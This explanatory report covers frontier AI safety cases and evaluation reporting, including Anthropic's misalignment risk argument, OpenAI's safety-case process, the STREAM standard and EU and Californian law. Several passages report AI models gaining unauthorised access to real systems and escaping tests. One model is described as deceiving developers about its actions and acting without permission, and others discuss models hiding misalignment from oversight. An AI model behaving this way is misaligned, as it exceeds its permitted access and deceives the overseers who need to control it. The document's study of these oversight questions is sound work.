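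If s is 8%, q must be about 2.2% to give each test its 10% error rate, and the chance of failing both is about 8%. Test 2 therefore reduces the risk of a mistake from 10% to about 8%, when it would have reduced it to 1% if the tests failed independently. The developer would learn more by repeating one test with different software than by adding a third test with the same software.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as when a novice breaks into a network with the model's help. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for instance if half the volunteers had no working copy of the model. An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim may not follow even if the evidence is sound, for instance if the volunteers did fail but had only one day, while a criminal has months.

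### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman described the company's 2025 pilot report on sabotage as the first safety case from a leading lab to address the risk of losing control of a misaligned model. Anthropic has since rebuilt the argument. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) started from what the company expected based on earlier models and the incentives in training. The August report has eight main claims and starts from what a model would be able to hide.

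In that report, Anthropic defines misalignment as a computation inside a model that could influence its output and that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. The threat is a model that uses its access within an organisation to raise the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic lists eight pathways, from undermining safety research to influencing decisions in major governments. The report excludes honest mistakes, such as careless code.

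For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk down as

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that remains unmitigated.

It then adds up the risks from three kinds of misalignment. The first is known misalignment, which the company already has reason to think exists. The other two are unknown misalignment that is pervasive, affecting a broad range of inputs, and unknown misalignment that is context-dependent, appearing in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss.

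| Kind of misalignment | Why the risk should be small | Whether Anthropic expects to mitigate the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence than for Claim 3 (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the abilities they would need to undermine oversight undetected. It isn't a term in the formula, but Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, as Mowshowitz notes in his review of the report. For example, Anthropic argues repeatedly that it would have seen signs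 of serious misalignment if there were any, which is a good argument only if a model couldn't have hidden them. Claim 1 therefore has the same role as the shared software in the example, on a larger scale.

When Anthropic updated the case in September, staff had used Mythos 5.1 for less time than Mythos 5, so the alignment assessment provided somewhat weaker evidence for Claims 3 and 4. Anthropic said this didn't significantly change its confidence in them, because "several convergent subclaims" support each one. This reasoning is sound when the subclaims can fail separately. But one subclaim is that Anthropic saw no severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models, and another is that its assessments gave such misalignment many chances to appear. Both depend on Claim 1, so they don't count as two independent supports.

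### From "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as very low. In April, with the release of Mythos Preview, it called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". On August 14, it raised the rating to low.

The stated reason was greater uncertainty after a series of disclosures. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of its own tests. In both cases the testers had deliberately run the models without cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic later identified a fourth incident of its own, from January.

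No test score had changed the rating. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low. The incidents mainly worked as undercutting defeaters. They didn't rebut the conclusion, because they were not catastrophes, and they gave little reason to doubt the published scores. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic found its first three incidents only when it reviewed old evaluations, and he asks whether the company would notice something worse. Anyone who shares that doubt should put less weight on every step in the argument that relies on "we would have seen it".

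Doubt about a claim can raise the estimated risk even if every test result stays the same, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, if Claim 1 is true, there is a 1% chance of pervasive misalignment and 20% of the resulting harm would remain unmitigated, which gives a risk of 0.2%. If Claim 1 is false, the absence of warning signs is much less reassuring and the harm is harder to stop, so suppose the figures are 10% and 90%, which give a risk of 9%. With a 1% chance that Claim 1 is false, the average risk is 0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 9%, or about 0.29%. With a 5% chance, it is 0.64%, more than twice as much, and about 70% of that comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false.

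Mowshowitz agrees that uncertainty about the model of the risk is enough to justify a rating of "low", but he disputes that the arguments supported "very low" in the first place. Claim 8 puts the risk from engineered misalignment alone at "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. Anthropic could answer that it uses "low" more loosely in Claim 8 than in the overall rating, but then it would have to define the word. Mowshowitz doesn't think a strict definition of the levels exists, and would lean towards "medium".

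In September, by contrast, a test result got worse but the rating stayed the same. Mythos 5.1 scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as Mythos Preview on one test of covert capabilities, though no higher on another. Anthropic kept Claim 1 because it had since strengthened its oversight, and judged that the new model was not significantly better at undermining oversight than Mythos Preview had been on its release. This is reasonable, since the danger depends on a model's abilities relative to the oversight it faces. But Anthropic's update to the claim doesn't give a score at which Claim 1 would have failed.

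The August decision was more cautious than the argument required, so the final rating came from a judgement outside the argument, much as it did in Anthropic's assessment of biological weapons. The company could bring that judgement into the case with a rule. For example, the rating could go up one level whenever an incident contradicts a prediction in the case, and stay there until the company has explained the incident.

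### OpenAI's policy of November 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that structured safety documentation should be compulsory before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that a case for an AI model is hard to make as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

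OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process by November 18, 2026, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model goes through three stages, with a safety review required to advance from one to the next: research in isolated environments, practical use by employees, and release to people outside the company. At each stage, OpenAI has to judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee them, so it is unclear which decisions reach either body.

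During training, OpenAI's safety case relies more on isolating and monitoring the model, because the company is less certain that the model is aligned. As access widens, it relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. A poor alignment result that is tolerable during research can therefore be decisive against releasing the model. Something like this happened in September with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI still hoped to train the same base model further. Mowshowitz isn't sure the guidelines for safety cases would be enough, but thinks fully implementing them would put the company "miles ahead" of current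 practice.

For a released model, OpenAI publishes a system card. The OpenAI card for GPT-6.2 has sections on safeguards and threat modelling as well as capabilities, but a card arranged by topic doesn't show how one claim depends on another. Outside assessors will publish something closer to that. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four of them: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI describes their work as complementing its safety cases, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will examine:

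- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The last claim supports the two before it. If a model's reasoning about subversion could escape detection, the absence of observed attempts would be much weaker evidence. Apollo's reports should therefore be most useful if they present the evidence for detectability in detail. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can assess.

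### Objections and replies

A developer that wants to release a model can start from the conclusion that it is safe and look for claims that lead there. Safety-case methods counter this by requiring the author to record defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) and to maintain the case throughout the system's life. An author can still choose weak defeaters, so this works better when an outsider adds some. METR (2025) did so for Anthropic's pilot report, arguing that Claude Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations wouldn't make obvious. METR said this slightly reduced its confidence but still agreed that the risk was low. A weak case can also make readers less confident. Mowshowitz assumed that the August report contained the best arguments Anthropic could find, and he became modestly less confident because he had expected stronger ones.

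Another objection is that confidence in each claim doesn't translate simply into confidence in the conclusion. If a conclusion needs eight claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all eight are true is 66% if they are independent. Depending on how they are related, it could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. None of these figures applies to Anthropic's case, because some of its eight claims are backups for others. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends working through the defeaters to locate and measure the uncertainty. A small doubt about Claim 1 then matters more than a larger doubt about a sub-claim with independent support.

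Readers may also think a safety case is stronger than it is, because numbered claims and a formula look like a proof. Mowshowitz observes that several steps in Anthropic's argument are accounting identities. For instance, all misalignment is either known or unknown, so dividing the risk that way is correct whatever the evidence. He is also unconvinced by Claim 7. He argues that when a developer has chosen eight dangers and prepared an answer to each, its success with those eight is little evidence about a danger it didn't think of.

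*Safety case template for frontier AI* partly addresses this by having authors list out-of-scope claims, so that readers don't mistake a narrow case for a general one. Readers still have to look past the steps that are true by definition to the underlying evidence. When Mowshowitz did this for Claim 4, he found little except Anthropic's experience so far, though he thinks the claim is probably true.

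## The STREAM reporting standard and how model reports scored against it

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM (a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports). To meet it, a developer has to explain how much each source of evidence contributed to its conclusion and which results would have changed that conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues say that a model report needs much less detail than a full safety case, and that a developer can give the main reasoning in a few paragraphs.

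### Scope and scoring

STREAM has eight authors, seven of them from GovAI, METR, SecureBio and Stanford HAI. They started from an earlier checklist by one of them, Luca Righetti, and revised their draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a late draft to score two recent model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response.

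Version 1 covers benchmarks of abilities related to chemical and biological weapons. Much of it also applies to red teaming and uplift studies, but these raise reporting questions of their own. A developer gets credit only for information in the report itself. If the paper that introduced a benchmark gives experts' scores and the model report leaves them out, the report doesn't meet the criterion on human performance.

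| Group | Criteria | What the report must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat each test relates to, what a score can show, an example question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, the graders and how far they agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, its safeguards, the methods for getting its best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, their uncertainty, results under other conditions |
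| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the test, or the reason for having no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and how the evidence supports it |

Some of the 28 criteria apply only to tests with human graders and others only to tests with automatic ones, so 19 to 23 usually apply to a single test. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and one point, or full credit, for also meeting a further requirement. For example, a report meets the minimum on uncertainty by giving a confidence interval, and gets full credit if it also states how many times the developer ran the test. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it gets full credit on every applicable criterion.

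Every STREAM criterion is worth the same, so a total score would give a report as much credit for stating the number of questions in a test as for stating which results would have changed the conclusion.

### What a single score can show

One criterion requires developers to state, for each test, whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, they must also give the range of scores that would count as such evidence, briefly justify it, and state whether they chose it before or after running the test. If a test was not central to the safety assessment, developers can say so and still get full credit. Readers of long system cards could then skip the tests that hardly mattered.

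McCaslin and colleagues wrote an example answer for every criterion. In their answer for this one, a developer treats a score below 60% on laboratory troubleshooting as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill, because science undergraduates score 60% and multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with real experiments. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence of the skill and would lead to more testing. Anthropic treats its automated tests for new biological weapons in the same way.

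A developer also has to decide how to treat a score close to the threshold. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%. If a score below 85% counts as reassuring, the model's score meets that standard but the upper end of its interval does not. A developer that hadn't decided beforehand which to use could pick the more convenient one afterwards.

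### How much each source of evidence contributed

The five criteria on interpretation apply once to the whole report. The developer must state what it concluded about the model's abilities and risk, and what it did as a result. For full credit, it must explain in words or numbers how much each evaluation contributed to the conclusion, and describe any other important evidence. If the developer used a fixed rule, such as reaching a threshold on three of five tests, it only has to state the rule.

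In the model answer, a developer rates an invented model as medium risk and sorts its evidence into four levels:

- **Primary:** an uplift study in which novices followed biological protocols, because it came closest to several critical steps of a real attack.
- **Important:** red teaming, which tested the safeguards under extreme conditions, and unpublished internal tests of 12 threat scenarios.
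- **Supporting:** a public multiple-choice benchmark, which is good for comparing models but may not measure practical skill.
- **Minor:** a test of knowledge about research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and a review by six government biosecurity experts.

This is more useful than the ranking alone because it includes the reasons. A reader who thinks the uplift study was too short can tell that the objection affects the developer's main evidence.

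However, primary evidence isn't necessarily decisive. If all the sources agreed, the rating could have stayed the same even if the uplift study had gone the other way. A fixed rule lets readers work out which results were decisive, but not why the developer chose that rule. STREAM requires a brief justification for the threshold on each test, but not for requiring three passes rather than two. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra omits even the rule, since it reports three passes out of four in biology without stating how many were needed.

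### Falsification conditions and pre-registration

A separate criterion covers decisiveness. The developer must state which evaluation results or other evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it pre-registered this interpretation, publicly or with a credible third party.

In the model answer, the developer told the British and American government AI institutes before testing that it would raise the model's risk level if at least three of these five conditions were met:

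- The model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
- Red teamers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- It causes a major increase in threat in four or more of the internal scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks it needs the next level of safeguards.

This rule doesn't fit well with the ranking of evidence in the other model answer. There, the uplift study is the primary evidence and the benchmarks are supporting or minor, but this rule counts each as one of five conditions. If the model improved novices' performance by 70 points and met no other condition, the rating would stay the same. A developer that considered the uplift study its best evidence might let a very large effect raise the rating by itself. The mismatch is easy to find because both the ranking and the rule are explicit,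 which is a good argument for requiring them.

STREAM requires a developer to state whether it pre-registered its interpretation, but doesn't require it to have done so. A developer could write its conditions after seeing the results, admit this and still get full credit, because STREAM scores only the quality of reporting. Conditions written afterwards deserve less trust, since someone who already knows that novices improved by 25 points can easily decide that 30 would have been worrying.

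### Time, forecasts and disagreement

The developer must also report how long its staff had to interpret the results before release. In the model answer, staff had two weeks to discuss the evidence and make a recommendation, and the release came ten days later. McCaslin and colleagues note that some past releases allowed only hours or days. The time allowed matters most when a conclusion rests on overall expert judgement, because experts who had one afternoon may not have looked for reasons to doubt the most convenient interpretation.

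Another criterion is whether the report forecasts how much better tools and methods could improve the model's performance over the next three to six months. For models that anyone can download, the forecast must cover 12 to 24 months, since the developer can't withdraw them. Full credit also requires a tentative prediction of when a model in the same family might reach the next threshold. A rating just below a threshold is less reassuring if the developer expects users to close the gap within months.

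Finally, the report must summarize any notable uncertainty or disagreement and explain how the company dealt with it. In the model answer, three of the safety team's eight members disagree with the majority. One finds the observations from the uplift study more worrying than its numbers, one thinks the red teaming was too short to represent well-resourced attackers, and one expects the model to cross the next threshold within three months. An outside panel supports the majority by two votes to one. The company's leaders keep the medium rating but bring forward the next evaluation.

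Such an account can be as informative as a falsification condition, because each dissenter points to evidence that a qualified person read differently. It may also be the hardest to get from a company, since a published dissent could embarrass the company or be used against it in a lawsuit if something later went wrong.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, three of the STREAM authors published *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), which compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025. All three appeared before STREAM, so the developers could not have written them to fit it.

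For most tests, two analysts independently graded the report on each criterion and wrote down their reasons. Only one analyst did the initial grading of the Gemini report. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. They sent the draft grades to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

No report met much more than half of the criteria that applied to any of the tests in this table.

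| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Errors in laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Biology research tasks (its highest count) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology, and knowledge related to weapons (its highest count) | 5 of 19 |

The reports did better as a group than individually. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report earned partial or full credit, and for eight of those, at least one earned full credit. Reed and colleagues conclude that each company could improve its reports a good deal by copying the others. For example, all three companies used the same virology test, but only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

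Missing details can affect a reader's judgement of a model's scores. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its scores were worrying. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and possibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favours the model because the experts took a harder version of the test, in which they had to find every correct answer instead of one.

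The choice of version also affected OpenAI's results. In the o3 report, OpenAI used the easier version, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio, which designed the test, ran both models on the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the report would have concluded that virology skills had stopped improving. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, and OpenAI did name the format it used, but OpenAI didn't explain that the easier version might be saturated.

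None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of these criteria, which call for example questions, full details of how the developers got the best performance from their models, and specific falsification conditions. The lack of examples is most serious for private tests. Anthropic described one as 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps in making them, and readers couldn't tell whether the questions called for simple facts or detailed plans.

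Anthropic came closest to stating falsification conditions, because it published a threshold for each benchmark. But it didn't explain what combination of results would have led to a higher rating. OpenAI set indicative thresholds internally, and Reed and colleagues encouraged it to share them more publicly.

These findings describe reports as of spring 2025 and may not hold for current ones. OpenAI, for example, has since published the thresholds for its biology tests. Reed and colleagues already had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. They also acknowledge that reasonable people could grade the same reports differently. The graders had helped write the standard.

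Later comparisons use different criteria, so they can't show how the STREAM scores have changed. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, and most other providers were below 60%. These overall scores depend on the priorities of the researchers, who gave safety evaluation 25% of the weight and critical risk another 20%. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also covers how developers evaluate risks, but as one part of a much broader survey of what they disclose.

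### When a fixed interpretation proves wrong

Developers can reasonably object to falsification conditions because they may learn something during testing that makes the planned interpretation wrong. A test may turn out to have faulty questions or, like Anthropic's DNA test, unreliable scoring. The model may also find an unintended shortcut.

STREAM lets a developer change its interpretation after pre-registering it, as long as it acknowledges the change. Reed and colleagues go further to accommodate companies that prefer overall judgement. They suggest that these companies pre-register an *indicative* set of results that would point to a substantially higher risk than expected, without having to follow it mechanically.

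Stating a condition in advance would be useful even if the developer can later abandon it, because readers would see what the developer had expected and why it changed its mind. They can't see that if the first interpretation they read is the final one. They could also track whether the changes tend to favor the developer. If honest corrections were independent and equally likely to go either way, four in a row would all make the developer's models look safer about 6% of the time. Such a run wouldn't prove bias, but it would justify asking harder questions about the next change.

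Companies also often write these reports on a tight release schedule. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of the criteria take only a few sentences to answer, and they provide a template. In it, the developer states the falsification condition by completing one sentence, which says that a higher risk level "would have been merited if" certain results had occurred. Agreeing on how to complete that sentence is the difficult part, and a company that can't do so may not have a clear decision rule.

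### Details that might help attackers

A stronger objection is that a detailed report on biological risks could help someone who wants to cause harm. Under STREAM, a developer may leave out dangerous details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that party. It can also redact details, as in the model answer for example questions, which removes the name of the pathogen and the laboratory steps but still shows what kind of task it is and that its difficulty is about average for the test.

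The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, has considered the same problem. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into three tiers by how widely developers should share it.

| Tier | Audience | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | General methods, models tested, main findings, limitations, one redacted example question |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results |
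| 3 | Those directly responsible for managing the risk | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private test sets |

The Frontier Model Forum's tiers are compatible with STREAM on some points. The Forum's guidance includes a redacted example question in the public tier, so the risk of misuse isn't a good explanation for why all three reports from 2025 lacked one. The Forum and STREAM differ on elicitation, the methods for getting a model's best performance. STREAM requires elicitation details unless they are sensitive, while the Forum reserves them mostly for trusted networks. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted these details to be public, but there wasn't enough agreement.

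The clearest conflict is over interpretation. The Forum would publish the overall level of risk, but would generally share a detailed explanation of what the results mean for that risk only with trusted networks. It would also keep the detailed methods of uplift studies out of public reports. Readers could then learn a model's risk rating without learning the reasons for it, and they would know least about uplift studies, which the STREAM model answer treats as primary evidence.

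Some interpretations are dangerous to publish. A developer that said its model could do everything needed for an attack except one named step would be telling attackers where they need other help. But a developer could say that a 30-point improvement among novices would have raised the rating, or that the uplift study counted for more than the benchmarks, without revealing such information. Developers could publish the decision rule and the importance of each test while keeping the technical findings in the second tier.

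The Forum also allows disclosure to depend on the results. Some of its experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. This makes sense, because outsiders need details of the testing to judge whether the developer tried hard enough to find the ability. These experts accept that a developer may publish little beyond the overall risk level once a model has crossed a threshold. The disadvantage is that suddenly publishing much less would reveal something about the results. A company could avoid this by deciding what to publish before it knows them.

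### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Two other reporting formats cover many more kinds of test than STREAM, but record less about conclusions. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on problems in reporting and proposes a short summary of a model's evaluations. The summary lists the types of input and the languages tested, each benchmark with its score and prompting method, the safety results, and any outside risk assessments. It has no field for how much a result counted or why. But the framework does call for a clear procedure for outsiders to challenge published claims, including a named team that must respond, and outsiders could use it to object to a decision rule.

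Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in the card for three models from public documents. For OLMo 2, an open model, they found only an average safety score of 80.6 across six datasets. That average could conceal a score of 20 on one dataset if the other five averaged about 93. For Gemini Flash 2.0, they found that Google had mentioned an internal safety review in a blog post but gave no specific findings.

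*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For each result, readers can see who reported it, whether it includes enough information to repeat the test, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, and whether other sources report a different score. They can also trace an aggregate score back to the benchmarks and scoring rules behind it. Of the results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

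The median completeness of the benchmarks' documentation was only 10.7%, partly because the system had a detailed description for just 211 of 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and those without one scored 11%. A benchmark with no description in the system therefore scored badly even if its creators had documented it well elsewhere. No benchmark had an entry in the field for pre-registration, but Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave most decisions made before testing to separate registries.

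Evaluation Cards don't record whether a score is good enough for a particular use, since that depends on the context and the law, so they don't explain why a developer considered 45% safe. Reuel and colleagues also warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present complete documentation as evidence of good evaluation. To discourage this, they give no grades or pass marks, but they do publish a completeness score. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the project, invites benchmark creators to raise that score by filling in missing information. This is a sensible way to get better documentation, but it also gives creators a number to advertise.

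STREAM has the same limitation. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet every criterion even if its tests are poor and its conclusion is wrong. They tried to prevent superficial compliance by asking for specific facts, but a developer can give a specific falsification condition that nobody expected to be met. For example, it could write that it would have raised its rating if the model had answered every question on every test correctly.

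## What European and Californian law requires developers to justify

STREAM is voluntary, but the European Union and California require some reporting from developers of the most powerful models. In Europe, most large developers have agreed to explain to a regulator, largely in confidence, why they consider a model's risk acceptable. In California, developers must publish summaries of their results but rarely have to give reasons.

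### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models on the European market. The heaviest duties apply to the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

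The Code of Practice describes one way to fulfil these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must prove its compliance another way and can expect more questions. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign.

The Code's rules on justification are in its chapter on safety and security, online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Independent experts led the drafting, assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter.

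### Justifying the rule and the conclusion

A signatory writes a framework, with the rules for all its models, and a Model Report, which applies those rules to a particular model.

The Code requires each signatory to describe and justify, in its framework, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The signatory must define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, for at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The signatory must also explain how it uses the tiers and why this keeps the risk acceptable.

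The signatory must also allow a safety margin for possible errors. For example, its tests may have missed some of the model's ability, the model may improve after the assessment, or attackers may get around the safeguards.

The Model Report must contain a detailed justification for accepting the model's risk, including the size of the safety margins. The signatory must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, describe how it decided to go ahead, and say whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

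Suppose a developer's framework sets a tier at the point where novices can complete 50% of the steps in a cyberattack with a model's help. In a trial, they complete 30%. The developer adds 10 points for future improvements and 5 for measurement error, and concludes that the model is below the tier because the total is 45%. A reader could work out that a trial result of 35% would have changed this conclusion, so the trial is decisive if 35% was a plausible result. The developer could also write that its justification would fail if new tools improved novices' performance by more than 15 points.

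The Code requires measurable risk tiers, but a signatory may express its estimate of the risk in words, such as "moderate", instead of precise figures. That would make it much harder to tell how bad a result would have had to be to change the conclusion.

Another difference from STREAM's falsification conditions is that the conditions in a Model Report can all concern future events. A developer could write that its justification would fail if criminals found a reliable way around its safeguards. Such a condition is useful, but it doesn't show which test results would have changed the release decision.

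If one of these conditions comes true, the signatory must update its Model Report within a reasonable time. The same applies if the model gains new abilities, if a serious incident involves it or a similar model, or if something else materially undermines the justification. A signatory must also normally provide an update every six months for its most capable models.

### What the regulator and the public see

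The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives the framework and the Model Report unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions. The Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, the scoring methods, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Companies submit these documents through a confidential platform, according to the European Commission.

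A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the justification and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, but most of the detailed test results can wait for the full report. The AI Office can therefore read the reasons for a release before it has most of the evidence needed to check them.

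The public gets much less, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but it doesn't have to include the justification or the conditions under which that justification would fail.

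Some gaps in public system cards may therefore be filled in the confidential reports. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't state how many biology tests a model must pass to be rated High, and Anthropic didn't publish the range of scores it associates with its higher tier for manipulation. Both companies have signed the Code, so the AI Office should be able to obtain this information. Outsiders can't tell whether it has, or whether the answers were convincing.

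### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission began enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can demand documents from a company, evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, require the company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

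The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions, one about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other about copyright and training data.

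In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems, and it sent further questions in November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information.

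It is unclear how far the Act covers models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

The questions that have become public are mostly about what companies did and what went wrong. The Commission hasn't publicly challenged a company's reasons for accepting a risk, but the incidents could lead it to do so, because an incident with an unreleased model can undermine the justification for a similar model already on sale. The signatory would then have to update its Model Report, and the Commission could ask why the original argument had seemed good enough.

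### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The list doesn't include manipulation, so a developer that has to define tiers for influence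 campaigns in Europe usually doesn't have to cover them in California.

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including setting and assessing capability thresholds, choosing safeguards based on the results, and reviewing the assessments before deciding to release a model. A developer could probably comply by writing that a committee reviews all the evidence and makes an overall judgement. Knowing this procedure wouldn't let a reader predict what the committee will decide.

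The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report, which can take the form of a system card, must summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps the framework called for.

California's SB 53 doesn't require a developer to say which evaluation results were decisive, so a developer can list ten results and a decision to release without explaining how the results led to the decision. The law requires a developer to publish its reasons in only two cases. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it redacts a document, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can.

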